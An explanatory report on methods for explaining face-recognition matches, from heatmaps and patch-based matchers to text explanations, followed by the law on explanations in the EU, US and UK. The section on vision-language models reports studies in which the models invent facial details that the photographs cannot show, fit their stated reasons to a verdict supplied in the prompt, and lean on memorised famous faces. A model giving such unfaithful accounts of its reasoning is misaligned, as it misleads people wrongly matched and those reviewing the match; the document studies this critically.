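CorrRISE does best at finding similar regions, but FGGB has a much better deletion score for dissimilar ones. Lu and colleagues explain that a non-matching pair already has a low similarity score, so hiding part of a face can hardly lower it further. Their correction also pastes the patches that a mask would hide onto the other person's face and measures how much the result still resembles that person, which is clearly less if the patches are very dissimilar. This improved the deletion score from 79.64 to 63.65, still well behind FGGB.

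Part of FGGB's lead may come from the test. If the program blackens the same area in two strangers' photographs, the system may match them because of the black areas. Lu and colleagues masked one photograph at a time in CorrRISE to avoid this problem. When both photographs are masked in the same place, a map that always marked the centre of the face could do well without showing where the faces differ.

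The scores also depend on small choices in the test set-up. In the original CorrRISE paper, Lu and colleagues gave xFace a deletion score of 35.21 on LFW, 12 points behind CorrRISE. In the extended version of the paper, the gap is two points. The newer test blurs every map before ranking the pixels, which may explain the smaller gap. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that such tests are also sensitive to how finely the program divides the image.

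Ozturk and colleagues added a control, a map with random values. They measured similarity scores instead of accuracy, so their figures are on a different scale. On LFW, xSSAB, an older gradient method, had an insertion score of 0.660, against 0.658 for the random map. For deletion, xSSAB was clearly better than random, at 0.481 against 0.658. xFace beat the random map on both tests, but each map needed 2,260 runs of the network and took about a minute on an ordinary processor.

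FAME's lead over CorrRISE was mostly small. On photographs of people in sunglasses, Zhang and Günther report deletion scores of 56.12 for FAME and 58.39 for CorrRISE with their deepest network. On the most distant surveillance photographs, which most resemble those in a police search, CorrRISE had the better deletion score (51.38 against 52.73) and FAME the better insertion score (60.15 against 58.79). For unobstructed faces in one data set, four of the five methods had the same deletion score of 50.60, so the test could not rank them.

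### Maps of candidates and false matches

For identification, Lu and colleagues removed pixels from the probe and measured how often the right person still ranked first in the gallery. The deletion scores were close, at 14.30 for CorrRISE, 14.67 for FGGB and 15.16 for xFace. To save computation, they averaged the probe's maps for the top five candidates. They therefore didn't test the separate maps of the gallery photographs that their own definition requires, or whether any map explains why one candidate ranked above another.

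Different methods can highlight different parts of the same candidate's face. In one example, CorrRISE and xFace highlighted the top candidate's nose and beard, xSSAB the eyebrows, and FGGB the nose. A detective who saw only one of these maps would have no reason to suspect that the others were different.

Lu and colleagues also show maps for pairs of strangers that ArcFace wrongly matched. These maps highlight the nose and mouth as similar, though less strongly than in correct matches, and show no large dissimilar region. ArcFace also matched another pair of strangers that a different network, AdaFace, did not. AdaFace's map for that pair showed strong dissimilar regions, while ArcFace's showed almost none. Lu and colleagues regard these maps as explanations of the errors, but the maps seem closer to just showing the scores in colour, since a high score will usually come with a lot of similarity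 on the map.

Their numerical tests don't settle this, because they score similarity maps only on pairs that really match. The inpainting test also leaves out false matches. So neither test checks the map that a wrongly matched person would most want, a similarity map of their own face and a stranger's.

### Evidence that no region map can show

A face network can also use patterns that extend over the whole image. *Beyond Spatial Explanations* (Huber and Damer, 2024) examines these patterns by frequency. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad shading, while high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture, some of it too faint for people to notice.

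Their method transforms both photographs, sets one band of frequencies to zero in each, and converts them back into images. It then measures how much the similarity score has changed:

$$h_B = |\text{score} - \text{score without band } B|$$

Suppose the pair that scored 0.62 scores 0.32 without the low frequencies, 0.50 without the middle ones and 0.56 without the high ones. The program scales the changes of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06 to add up to 1, then draws the resulting shares of 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% as bars. As with eyes and noses, removing two bands together may not change the score by the sum of their separate changes. Another version of the plot keeps the sign of each change to show whether the band raised or lowered the score.

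The method needs only the scores. Huber and Damer applied it to two networks and 6,000 pairs of photographs, and intend it to supplement region maps. If a network relies on fine texture across the whole face, a region map may show only a red cheek, and a viewer will probably think the network used the cheek's shape. The frequency plot corrects that impression but doesn't show where the texture is or what caused it.

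Some of this evidence may be impossible to explain to a lay person. Huber and Damer cite an argument by Ilyas and colleagues that if a model relies on patterns people can't understand, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to them.

### Matchers built from small patches

Developers can avoid post-hoc heatmaps by building a matcher whose score is a sum of regional contributions. Ozturk and colleagues did this with RRFNet, short for restricted receptive field network. It cuts each face photograph into 33 overlapping patches, 28 pixels wide, and a single network turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers. The average of these lists is the embedding of the face. The similarity score is then

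$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_i^A \cdot f_j^B}{\big\|\sum_i f_i^A\big\|\,\big\|\sum_j f_j^B\big\|}$$

where $f_i^A$ is the list for patch $i$ of photograph $A$. Each of the 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs of patches makes an exact contribution. If each face had only two patches, a score of 0.62 might consist of 0.30 from comparing the eyes with the eyes, 0.20 from nose with nose, and 0.05 and 0.07 from the two mixed pairs.

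This readability costs almost no accuracy on standard test sets:

| Matcher | Average accuracy on seven test sets |
|---|---|
| ArcFace, whole face | 95.09% |
| RRFNet, patches 56 pixels wide | 95.46% to 95.69% |
| RRFNet, patches 28 pixels wide | 94.99% to 95.20% |
| Patches 28 pixels wide, compared only with the same position | 93.12% |
| BagNet-17, an older patch design for recognising objects | 91.06% |

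The figures are ranges because Ozturk and colleagues varied how many patches they hid during training. On the hardest set, the version with small patches was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than ArcFace. It also took 81 hours to train instead of 17. The tests didn't measure how often RRFNet would confuse strangers at a threshold as strict as NIST's or in a gallery of millions.

RRFNet's own maps had better deletion and insertion scores than xFace's maps of ArcFace, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the two methods explained different networks. Ozturk and colleagues also blurred the most important regions in pairs of strangers, usually the nose and eyes, and the similarity scores fell sharply. This is some evidence that the contributions also identify why the matcher gives two different people a high similarity score.

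The contributions are still hard to read because there are more than a thousand of them and many link different parts of the face. In matching pairs from LFW, only 46.2% of patches were most similar to the patch in the same position, and the share fell to 20.3% where one photograph could be a profile. The contributions also don't predict exactly what would happen if someone covered the eyes, because that would also change the formula's denominator. Like a heatmap, an exact contribution of 0.30 from the eyes doesn't show what about the eyes produced it. An agency would have to replace its matcher to get these contributions, and they would not explain matches that the old system had already made.

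## Explaining a face match in words

A heatmap can show a red patch on the nose, but the reader has to work out what it means. A written explanation seems to solve this problem. The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) gives an example that mentions "similar eyebrow curvature, matching nose bridge width, and aligned mouth corners", and argues that such language can make face recognition much more transparent and accountable. Whether it does depends on how the explanation is produced. In one design, software measures how the matcher's output changes when parts of the face are missing, and a language model only puts the results into words. In the other, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, compares the photographs itself and gives its own reasons.

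### Putting measurements into sentences

Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, used the first design to explain FaceNet, an established face recognition network:

1. Divide the face into named regions. They tried a set of 13 broad regions, another set of 13 that separates left from right, and a set of 30 smaller regions.
2. Rank the regions by their importance to the network across many photographs, using LIME, KernelSHAP or a third method called MAGE.
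3. Remove one region from both photographs of a pair and compare them again. Repeat this for every region.
4. Multiply each change in the score by a weight that depends on the region's rank.
5. Give the results to a language model and ask for a short explanation of the score.

The weighted change for region $n$ is

$$\Delta S_n = (s - O_n)\,\big(S_{AB} - S_{A'B'}\big)$$

where $s$ is the number of regions, $O_n$ is the region's rank (starting at 0), and the two scores are those before and after the removal. If the score falls, the method labels the region similar, and if it rises, dissimilar.

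The weights depend on both the pair in question and the network's general behaviour. With 30 regions, the top-ranked region gets a weight of 0.30 if removing it lowers the score by 0.01, while the region ranked 26th gets only 0.25 even if removing it lowers the score by 0.05. Removing a region from both photographs can also make them more alike, the problem Lu and colleagues avoided by masking one photograph at a time.

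To test the rankings, Doh and colleagues hid regions one after another, starting with the most important, and compared the effect with that of hiding them in random order. They measured changes in the embeddings of 750 photographs and in the scores of 350 pairs. Every method beat the random order at some point, and LIME did best. These tests support the ranking in step 2, but they don't check the results for a single pair or the sentences describing those results.

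The sentences contained errors. Three small language models received the same table of ten regions for a pair with a similarity of 64%. The table below compares five of the measurements with the texts from two of the models, Beagle and Zephyr.

| Region | Measured value | Beagle's text | Zephyr's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower area around the right eye | −0.0041 | Less alike | Dissimilar |
| Central forehead | −0.0002 | More similar | Similar |
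| Right cheek | −0.0001 | More similar | Dissimilar |
| Left cheek | +0.0001 | More similar | Not mentioned |
| Left side of the nose | +0.0003 | Less alike | Similar |

Beagle's text was wrong about three of the five regions it named. Zephyr's named nine regions and was wrong only about the forehead. The third model, CodeLlama, described the same five regions first as different and then as similar. With a less detailed prompt, it also mentioned the distance between the eyes, although it had received only the table and no photographs.

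Doh and colleagues then surveyed 61 people recruited through social media and university mailing lists. Of these, 78% preferred named regions and 12% preferred an ordinary LIME heatmap. One participant who preferred the heatmap didn't want human-friendly terms "if it's less accurate as to what it's actually doing". Among the texts, Beagle's was the most popular, with about 43% of the votes, and Zephyr's, the most accurate, came last with about 24%. The survey measured only preference, and participants didn't have to predict a score or spot a mistake.

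Another participant could not understand where the 64% came from. The complaint was fair, because the ten values in the table add up to −0.0095 and don't account for the score.

A program could avoid the language model's errors by putting the measurements into fixed sentences, such as "Hiding the right eye in both photographs raised the score by 0.02." These sentences are duller than Beagle's text, but anyone who can run the matcher can check them.

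### Models that compare the faces themselves

In *VerLM*, Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two faces and explain its decision. It passes embeddings from a face recognition network to GPT-2, an early language model. Another model, Llama, wrote the explanations used for training, one for each of 79,771 pairs of photographs. Llama first described each face separately. Then, given both descriptions and the correct answer, it wrote a paragraph on why the photographs did or did not show the same person.

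VerLM therefore learned to imitate justifications for answers that Llama already had. In one example with two photographs of the same woman, the training text gives "the level of detail regarding facial hair" as the minor difference. This is a difference between Llama's descriptions rather than between the faces. Hannan and colleagues write that human annotators verified the texts, but don't explain how.

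VerLM was evaluated by how closely its explanations resembled Llama's. On METEOR, a measure of overlap in wording and meaning, VerLM scored 0.40 and a simpler model 0.33. The paper reports no false match or false non-match rates. An explanation can resemble Llama's and still be wrong about the face. For a pair that Llama described as a bald man with blue eyes, VerLM mentioned dark brown eyes and a slight difference in hair colour and style.

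Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*. They chose four general-purpose vision-language models from 15 candidates and gave them 200,000 pairs of photographs from the LFW test set, half of them showing the same person. Each model returned a justification and a similarity score between 0 and 1. In a second stage, one model received the results of two others and made the final decision. Estrada-Real and colleagues tested 12 combinations of models, each with four different selections of scores, justifications and photographs as input.

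The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The last two columns show the share of same-person pairs that each system missed at stricter thresholds.

| System | Equal error rate | Missed at a false match rate of 0.1% | Missed at a false match rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace, a dedicated matcher | 5.57% | 6.12% | 6.20% |
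| AdaFace, a dedicated matcher | 5.62% | 6.05% | 6.13% |
| Gemma 4 | 1.30% | 6.88% | 21.38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.52% | 15.50% | 42.65% |
| Ovis 2.6 | 2.99% | 36.85% | 65.22% |
| InternVL3 | 3.29% | 34.13% | 63.58% |
| InternVL3, given the scores of Qwen and Gemma | 1.17% | 5.17% | 22.02% |
| Gemma, given the photographs and the scores and justifications of Qwen and InternVL3 | 1.06% | 7.20% | 30.52% |

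Estrada-Real and colleagues conclude that their best combination is more accurate than dedicated matchers, but this holds only at lenient thresholds. At a false match rate of 1.06%, searching a gallery of a million would return about 10,600 strangers. At a rate of 0.01%, the same combination missed five times as many same-person pairs as AdaFace. One likely reason is that vision-language models mostly return scores in steps of 0.05, so many pairs have the same score and no threshold can separate them.

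The dedicated matchers also did suspiciously badly in the fusion study. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, found that AdaFace missed only 0.91% of same-person pairs from LFW at a false match rate of 0.01%. Its equal error rate must have been 0.91% or lower, which is better than any combination in the fusion study. The two studies used different pairs, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. In the fusion study, AdaFace's misses hardly changed between the two strict thresholds, which suggests that most of these pairs failed for a reason other than the strictness of the threshold, such as software cropping the wrong face from a group photograph.

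### Famous faces

LFW consists of news photographs, mostly of public figures. A vision-language model that recognises the same politician in both photographs can answer correctly without comparing the faces, and a reader could not tell this from its description of a matching jawline. The model could not rely on such recognition for a stranger filmed by a shop camera. Estrada-Real and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included public data sets like LFW.

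Two studies suggest that such models use memory in related tasks. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) tested how they estimate people's ages. Given a photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32, Gemma 3 estimated 50, close to his age when its training data ended, and heavy noise in the image did not change the estimate. For celebrities that the models recognised, using memory shifted estimates by an average of about 1.5 years with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.3 years with Gemma 4, the best single model in the fusion study. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tested models on altered versions of well-known images. Of the 30 models that detected more than one in ten swapped details, 21 were much worse at detecting erased ones, which suggests that they relied on their memory of the original.

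Vision-language models also do much worse on some collections of faces than on others. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), at a false match rate of 1%, one model recognised 96.2% of same-person pairs from LFW but only 43.0% from a version with larger differences in pose. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, tested smaller models than those in the fusion study. The best had an equal error rate of 5.13% on one collection and 29.46% on another, where it had fewer photographs of each person.

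These collections are harder than LFW as well as different from it, so the results don't show how much of the success on LFW came from memory. A fairer test would use photographs of private people that are newer than the models' training data. Such a test is feasible, since Imgrund and colleagues collected 200 new images from a video platform for their study of age. Until someone runs one on face matching, the LFW results are weak evidence of how well these models compare strangers.

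### Invented details and borrowed verdicts

Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 10,000 difficult pairs, many with extreme differences in pose. Even when the verdict was correct, the explanations frequently mentioned facial details that the photographs could not confirm. In one correct match, one photograph showed the face in profile and the other from the front, yet GPT-4o described a similar forehead, jawline, nose and ear structure. The study gives no count of how often this happened, and newer models may invent fewer details.

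Giving GPT-4o the scores and decisions of dedicated face matchers made its own decisions more accurate. It then rejected 98.6% of different-person pairs and accepted 75.1% of same-person pairs. Its explanations did not consistently become more faithful, however. A commercial matcher, which gives no explanations, rejected 100% of the different-person pairs and accepted 99.69% of the same-person pairs.

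The study also measures how strongly an explanation points towards a match. One statistical model learns what explanations of same-person pairs look like, and another does the same for different-person pairs. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{same person})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{different people})}$$

and the resulting score is Λ/(1 + Λ). A text four times as likely under the first model gets 4/5 = 0.8. As Sony, Jain and Ross point out, this doesn't show whether the details are real, because an invented description of matching ears would raise the score as much as a true one.

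Readers may not catch such inventions. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026), 40 volunteers had up to 15 seconds to judge whether a model's text matched an image. The median response to one hard-to-detect false statement took 2.3 seconds, so many people probably accepted it without checking.

An accurate description can also support a wrong match. Estrada-Real and colleagues examined one pair of strangers that Gemma scored at 0.92. Its justification described specific, visible features that both faces had, but other people have them too. The texts were more useful when a photograph contained several people. In one case they showed that two models had compared the wrong faces, which a third model detected. However, Estrada-Real and colleagues checked only a few selected cases, and adding justifications to the scores barely changed the error rates across all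 the pairs.

The 2025 study by Sony and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on whether the stated reasons determine the answer. They gave GPT-4o 200 pairs of photographs from LFW with three prompts. The first included AdaFace's score and verdict and asked GPT-4o to explain the verdict. The second gave the score without naming AdaFace or stating a verdict. The third asked only whether the photographs showed the same person, and why. The table shows how often GPT-4o's own conclusion was correct.

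| AdaFace's result | Score and verdict given | Score given | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong match | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Wrong non-match | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct match | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct non-match | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The photographs were the same each time, so the prompt caused the difference. For one wrong match, GPT-4o listed eye spacing as a reason for the match after the first prompt and against it after the neutral question. GPT-4o often described differences between two strangers and still concluded that they matched. The first prompt asks for a defence of the verdict, but an analyst who wants to explain a match to a detective might easily write it that way. The perfect results for the neutral question may also be partly due to famous faces in the photographs.

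### The score of the matcher that was used

Suppose an agency's matcher gives two photographs a score of 0.62, and an analyst gives the photographs to a vision-language model and asks why they match. The model generates an answer saying that the noses are alike. It could have generated the same answer if the agency had used another matcher that scored the pair at 0.20, because its only inputs are the photographs and the question. The answer therefore can't explain why this matcher returned 0.62. Adding the score to the prompt makes the answer depend on it, but as the AdaFace experiment shows, the model may then produce reasons to fit whatever score it is given.

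The two systems could also agree for different reasons. In the earlier example of a pair that scored 0.62, hiding the eyes undid the match, but hiding the nose did not. An explanation based on the nose would sound reasonable but miss the region that mattered more.

A vision-language model can still be useful as a second opinion. Sony and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs of photographs of different people from another collection that AdaFace had wrongly matched, and GPT-4o correctly rejected 68% of them. But it also failed to recognise 19% of 2,000 difficult same-person pairs, and on a broader sample, combining its scores with AdaFace's brought no improvement. A rejection would give a wrongly matched man a reason to ask for a human review, though it wouldn't explain why AdaFace had matched him. If the model's text mentions his nose, someone with access to the matcher can hide the nose in one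 photograph and rerun the comparison to see whether the result changes.

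## What the law entitles a person to learn about a face match

A person matched by face recognition can almost never test the system themselves, so they have to ask the organisation that used it. What the organisation must tell them depends on the country and on whether a company or the police made the match. The European Union has three separate laws on this. The United States has no comparable federal law, and its clearest rules come from court cases about arrests and prosecutions.

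### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to companies and most public bodies, but not to police investigating crimes. If a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A bank makes such a decision if its software compares a new customer's selfie with their identity card and refuses the account without human review.

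Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this phrase required. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in case C-203/22, which it summarises in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. But the information the agency later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

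The court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The company must do this however complex its system is. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the method Wachter and colleagues had proposed. They had thought the law lacked the right to an explanation that the court recognised.

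The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A bank could not satisfy them with a vision-language model's account of why a selfie didn't match an identity card, because the bank's own matcher made the comparison. A counterfactual explanation is also possible for faces, though it involves changing photographs rather than debts and incomes. If the selfie scored 0.34, below a threshold of 0.40, and a second selfie in better light scores 0.52, the customer knows that the first photograph was at least part of the problem.

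Dun & Bradstreet had refused to reveal more because of trade secrecy. An expert for the Austrian court thought the woman needed the formula, the values the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores to check them against. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law did.

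This procedure could matter a great deal after a false match, because the other photograph shows a stranger, who also has privacy rights. An organisation that refuses to show the photograph would have to let an authority or court weigh the stranger's rights against the matched person's interests.

The right has a large gap, however. If a shop's system matches a customer with a photograph of a known thief and a guard decides to throw the customer out, the decision is not fully automated. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. A customer could argue that the same applies to producing a match if the guard acts on every match. Even if that argument fails, the customer can request the personal data the shop holds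 about them.

### When the police do the matching

Police investigating crimes come under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which each EU country has written into its own law. Article 14 entitles people to the data the police hold about them, the purpose and legal basis for using it, and any available information about where it came from. The article doesn't mention the logic of automated decisions, so the ruling in C-203/22 does not apply directly.

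Article 11 of the directive prohibits decisions by computer alone that harm a person's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law allows such decisions and provides safeguards. These must include at least the right to human intervention. The directive's preamble also lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards, but a preamble doesn't create a right by itself. An officer usually reviews the candidate list before anyone acts on it, so Article 11 will seldom apply to a face search.

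Countries may also let the police delay or refuse access to protect an investigation. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf, but the authority may tell them only that it has done so. The directive requires police systems to log each search, with the time, the reason and, as far as possible, the officer's name. An authority or court could learn from the log how an officer came to search for a face, but not why the network gave two faces a high score.

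### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system, which the GDPR right mostly does not cover. It entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The person has to ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system.

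The right in Article 86 applies if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. EU or national law can make further exceptions, and the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It could therefore add most to a person's rights in police cases, where the directive gives no right to an explanation.

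An explanation of the system's role does not have to explain how the model works. A police force could tell a man that its search returned ten candidates, that an analyst chose him from the third position, and that a witness then identified him. This would probably describe the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, but the man would still not know why the network gave his photograph such a high score.

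*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the entry for "remote biometric identification systems". These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The entry excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A separate entry covers systems that identify people in migration, asylum and border control, but excludes the verification of travel documents.

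| Use of face recognition | In Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Police search a gallery with a still from a shop camera | Yes |
| Cameras compare people in the street with a watchlist | Yes, where the law permits it |
| A border authority searches a database to identify a migrant | Yes |
| A passport gate compares a traveller with their passport | No |
| A bank compares a selfie with an identity card | No |
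| A phone checks its owner's face | No |

A woman whom a passport gate keeps rejecting therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86. If an officer checks her passport by hand and lets her through, she probably has none under the GDPR either, because the officer, not the computer, made the final decision.

### Whether Article 86 moved to 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for face recognition, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, except for one paragraph about guidelines. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and the regulation did not amend it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026.

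But it can apply to almost nothing before December 2027. Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Article 111 also exempts deployers of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless the design changes significantly after that date. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also interprets the cut-off for existing systems as moving to the new deadline. A court could still disagree, because Article 111 refers to the date on which Chapter III applies, and one section of that chapter has applied since August 2025.

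The wait will be longer for many systems. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, if a vendor sold one unit of a model before the deadline, later units are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private company's system could remain exempt indefinitely. Vendors retrain their networks often, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether courts treat retraining as a significant change in design.

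The regulation also postponed two duties in Article 26 that matter to people matched by face recognition. One requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used on them, though separate rules apply to the police. The other forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a search of recorded images. Until the first duty applies, many people won't know that a system was used on them, so they won't know to ask about it.

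### Thirteen requests in New Jersey

The US Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and New Jersey also requires them to disclose all other relevant material. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court applied these rules to a robbery case in which detectives had used face recognition to find the suspect. It ordered the prosecution to hand over all thirteen items the defence had requested, including the face recognition software's source code.

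A trial judge then ordered the same thirteen items for Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors had charged with a murder in Jersey City. The prosecution appealed, and the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *State v. Tybear Miles* on 24 June 2026.

The police had shown an informant a video of men near the scene, recorded a few minutes before the shooting. The informant, who had not seen the shooting, knew one of them as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. An officer ran the profile photograph through a face recognition system and reported a "positive match" for Miles. Miles's sister and a former girlfriend later recognised him in pictures from about 90 minutes before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

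The prosecution handed over four pages of results, apparently from two searches that each returned ten candidates. One search ranked Miles eighth, and the other had five different images of him in the first five places. The state police had no record of any request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was very unclear where the results had come from.

These results show why a defendant needs facts about every search. A heatmap for the second search might make Miles's match look convincing, but it could not show that another search had ranked seven candidates above him. The difference in ranking could come from the photograph, the gallery or the software, and four pages of results were not enough to tell which.

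The prosecution argued that face recognition was irrelevant because it was only an investigative tool and would not be evidence at the trial. The court disagreed because information about the searches could help the defence question the witnesses' identifications, criticise the investigation and suggest that someone else was guilty. The table shows how the court's order applies to the thirteen items.

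| Item requested | Result in *Miles* |
|---|---|
| Name, maker, version and year of the software | Disclose |
| Source code | Refused for now |
| List of facial measurements the system uses, and their weights | Not named in the order; refused for now if proprietary |
| Error rates and how the maker calculated them | Disclose public documents |
| Results in NIST tests | Disclose |
| Original probe photograph | Disclose |
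| Edited copies of the probe and a list of the edits | Disclose |
| Matched database photograph, with its rank and score | Partly disclosed already |
| Scale on which the system scores candidates | Disclose |
| Candidate list | Partly disclosed already |
| Details of the database | Disclose information about the database |
| Analyst's report and notes | Disclose |
| Analyst's name and training | Disclose |

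The court rejected a fixed checklist but said that a fair trial would require at least this kind of basic information in most cases. The ruling binds only New Jersey courts and helps only people facing criminal charges.

### Why the court refused the source code

For trade secrets, New Jersey courts use a two-step test from *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 ruling on DNA software. The side that wants to keep information secret must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a particular need for the information. Judges consider how specific the request is, whether an expert supports it, and whether an order restricting who may see the material would protect the company.

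The trial judge in *Miles* had skipped both steps. In *Arteaga*, an expert had explained in detail why the defence needed the information. Miles had no such expert, and his lawyer told the New Jersey Supreme Court that he didn't know how helpful the source code would be. The court therefore reversed that part of the order but left Miles free to ask again once he knows more about the system.

The refusal may matter less to him than it seems. Source code can show how developers arranged a network's layers and trained it, but the network's behaviour also depends on its trained parameters. The expert in *Arteaga* also wanted information about the training data and the system's accuracy for people in the relevant group. The request for a list of measurements fits an older kind of face recognition, because a modern network's embeddings contain no such list.

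None of the thirteen items would let the defence run the system. An expert who could submit photographs and read the scores could hide parts of the probe, try another picture of Miles or repeat both searches without seeing the source code. These tests would check the matcher more directly than reading its code and reveal much less of what the vendor wants to protect.

### A match without other evidence

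Another American case concerns what police must find out before they arrest someone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police had arrested Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank.

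The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether Osorio's account is true.

The ruling concerns what else the detective knew and what he told the judge who issued the arrest warrant. It doesn't require anyone to explain the match to Osorio. The Kentucky judge saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have got the warrant if he had fully described how he identified Osorio. Explaining the network could not have replaced the missing evidence, because even a faithful account of why two faces scored highly doesn't show that anyone was at a bank.

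### The United Kingdom in 2026

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. British courts may consider the ruling in C-203/22 but don't have to follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection rules took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make more decisions by computer alone. They must tell people about significant decisions made this way, and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, these safeguards don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision.

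Separate rules for British police give people access to their data but not to the logic of a face match. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated law for police face recognition. Until such a law is in force, people have to rely on data protection, human rights and equality law.

Equality law already limits how far police can rely on a vendor's trade secrecy. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The vendor had kept details of its training data secret. The court found this understandable for a company, but said the secrecy did not excuse the force from its own duty to check. This duty can lead police to test a system for bias, but it doesn't give a matched person an explanation of their own score.

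### Explaining the model or disclosing how people used it

These laws and rulings call for different kinds of information:

| Rule | Explanation of the model | Facts about its use |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if a computer alone made the decision | The person's data and how the organisation used them |
| Law Enforcement Directive | No | The person's data, their origin and the purpose, unless police may withhold them |
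| AI Act, Article 86 | Only as far as needed to explain the system's role | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| *Miles* | Not for now | The software, its known error rates, the photographs, the results and the analyst |
| *Osorio* | No | Other evidence for the arrest, and how police identified the suspect |

Facts about how the police used the system will often help a wrongly matched person more than an explanation of the model would. The candidate list can reveal other suspects, and the probe image, the one submitted for the search, can show that an analyst edited the face beforehand. Neither requires anyone to understand a neural network, and a police force can disclose both without revealing the vendor's secrets.

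But they don't show why the network gave two particular faces a high score. Of these rules, only the GDPR clearly requires such an explanation, and it doesn't cover criminal investigations by the police. A customer whose bank automatically rejects their selfie therefore has a stronger right to an explanation of the model than a man the police arrest after a face search.

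## What an explanation to the affected person should contain

The law sets a minimum for what an organisation must tell people, but not all of that information is useful to them. To find out what people want to know, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people with little experience of AI for *Information That Matters* (2024), including job-seekers, employment counsellors, care workers and pensioners. Each participant considered either software that predicts a job-seeker's chances of finding work or a wristband that detects falls. They could question a researcher for half an hour before voting on whether to adopt it.

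The participants asked 187 questions about the system itself, such as its inputs and errors, 89 about how people would use it, 69 about its background and 43 about its data. They asked many of the technical questions only after the researchers handed out a list of questions collected from AI developers and designers, but they asked about errors and limits without the list. People who saw high risks wanted to know why an organisation was introducing the system at all. One job-seeker asked to see their own results and asked whether there was a right of appeal.

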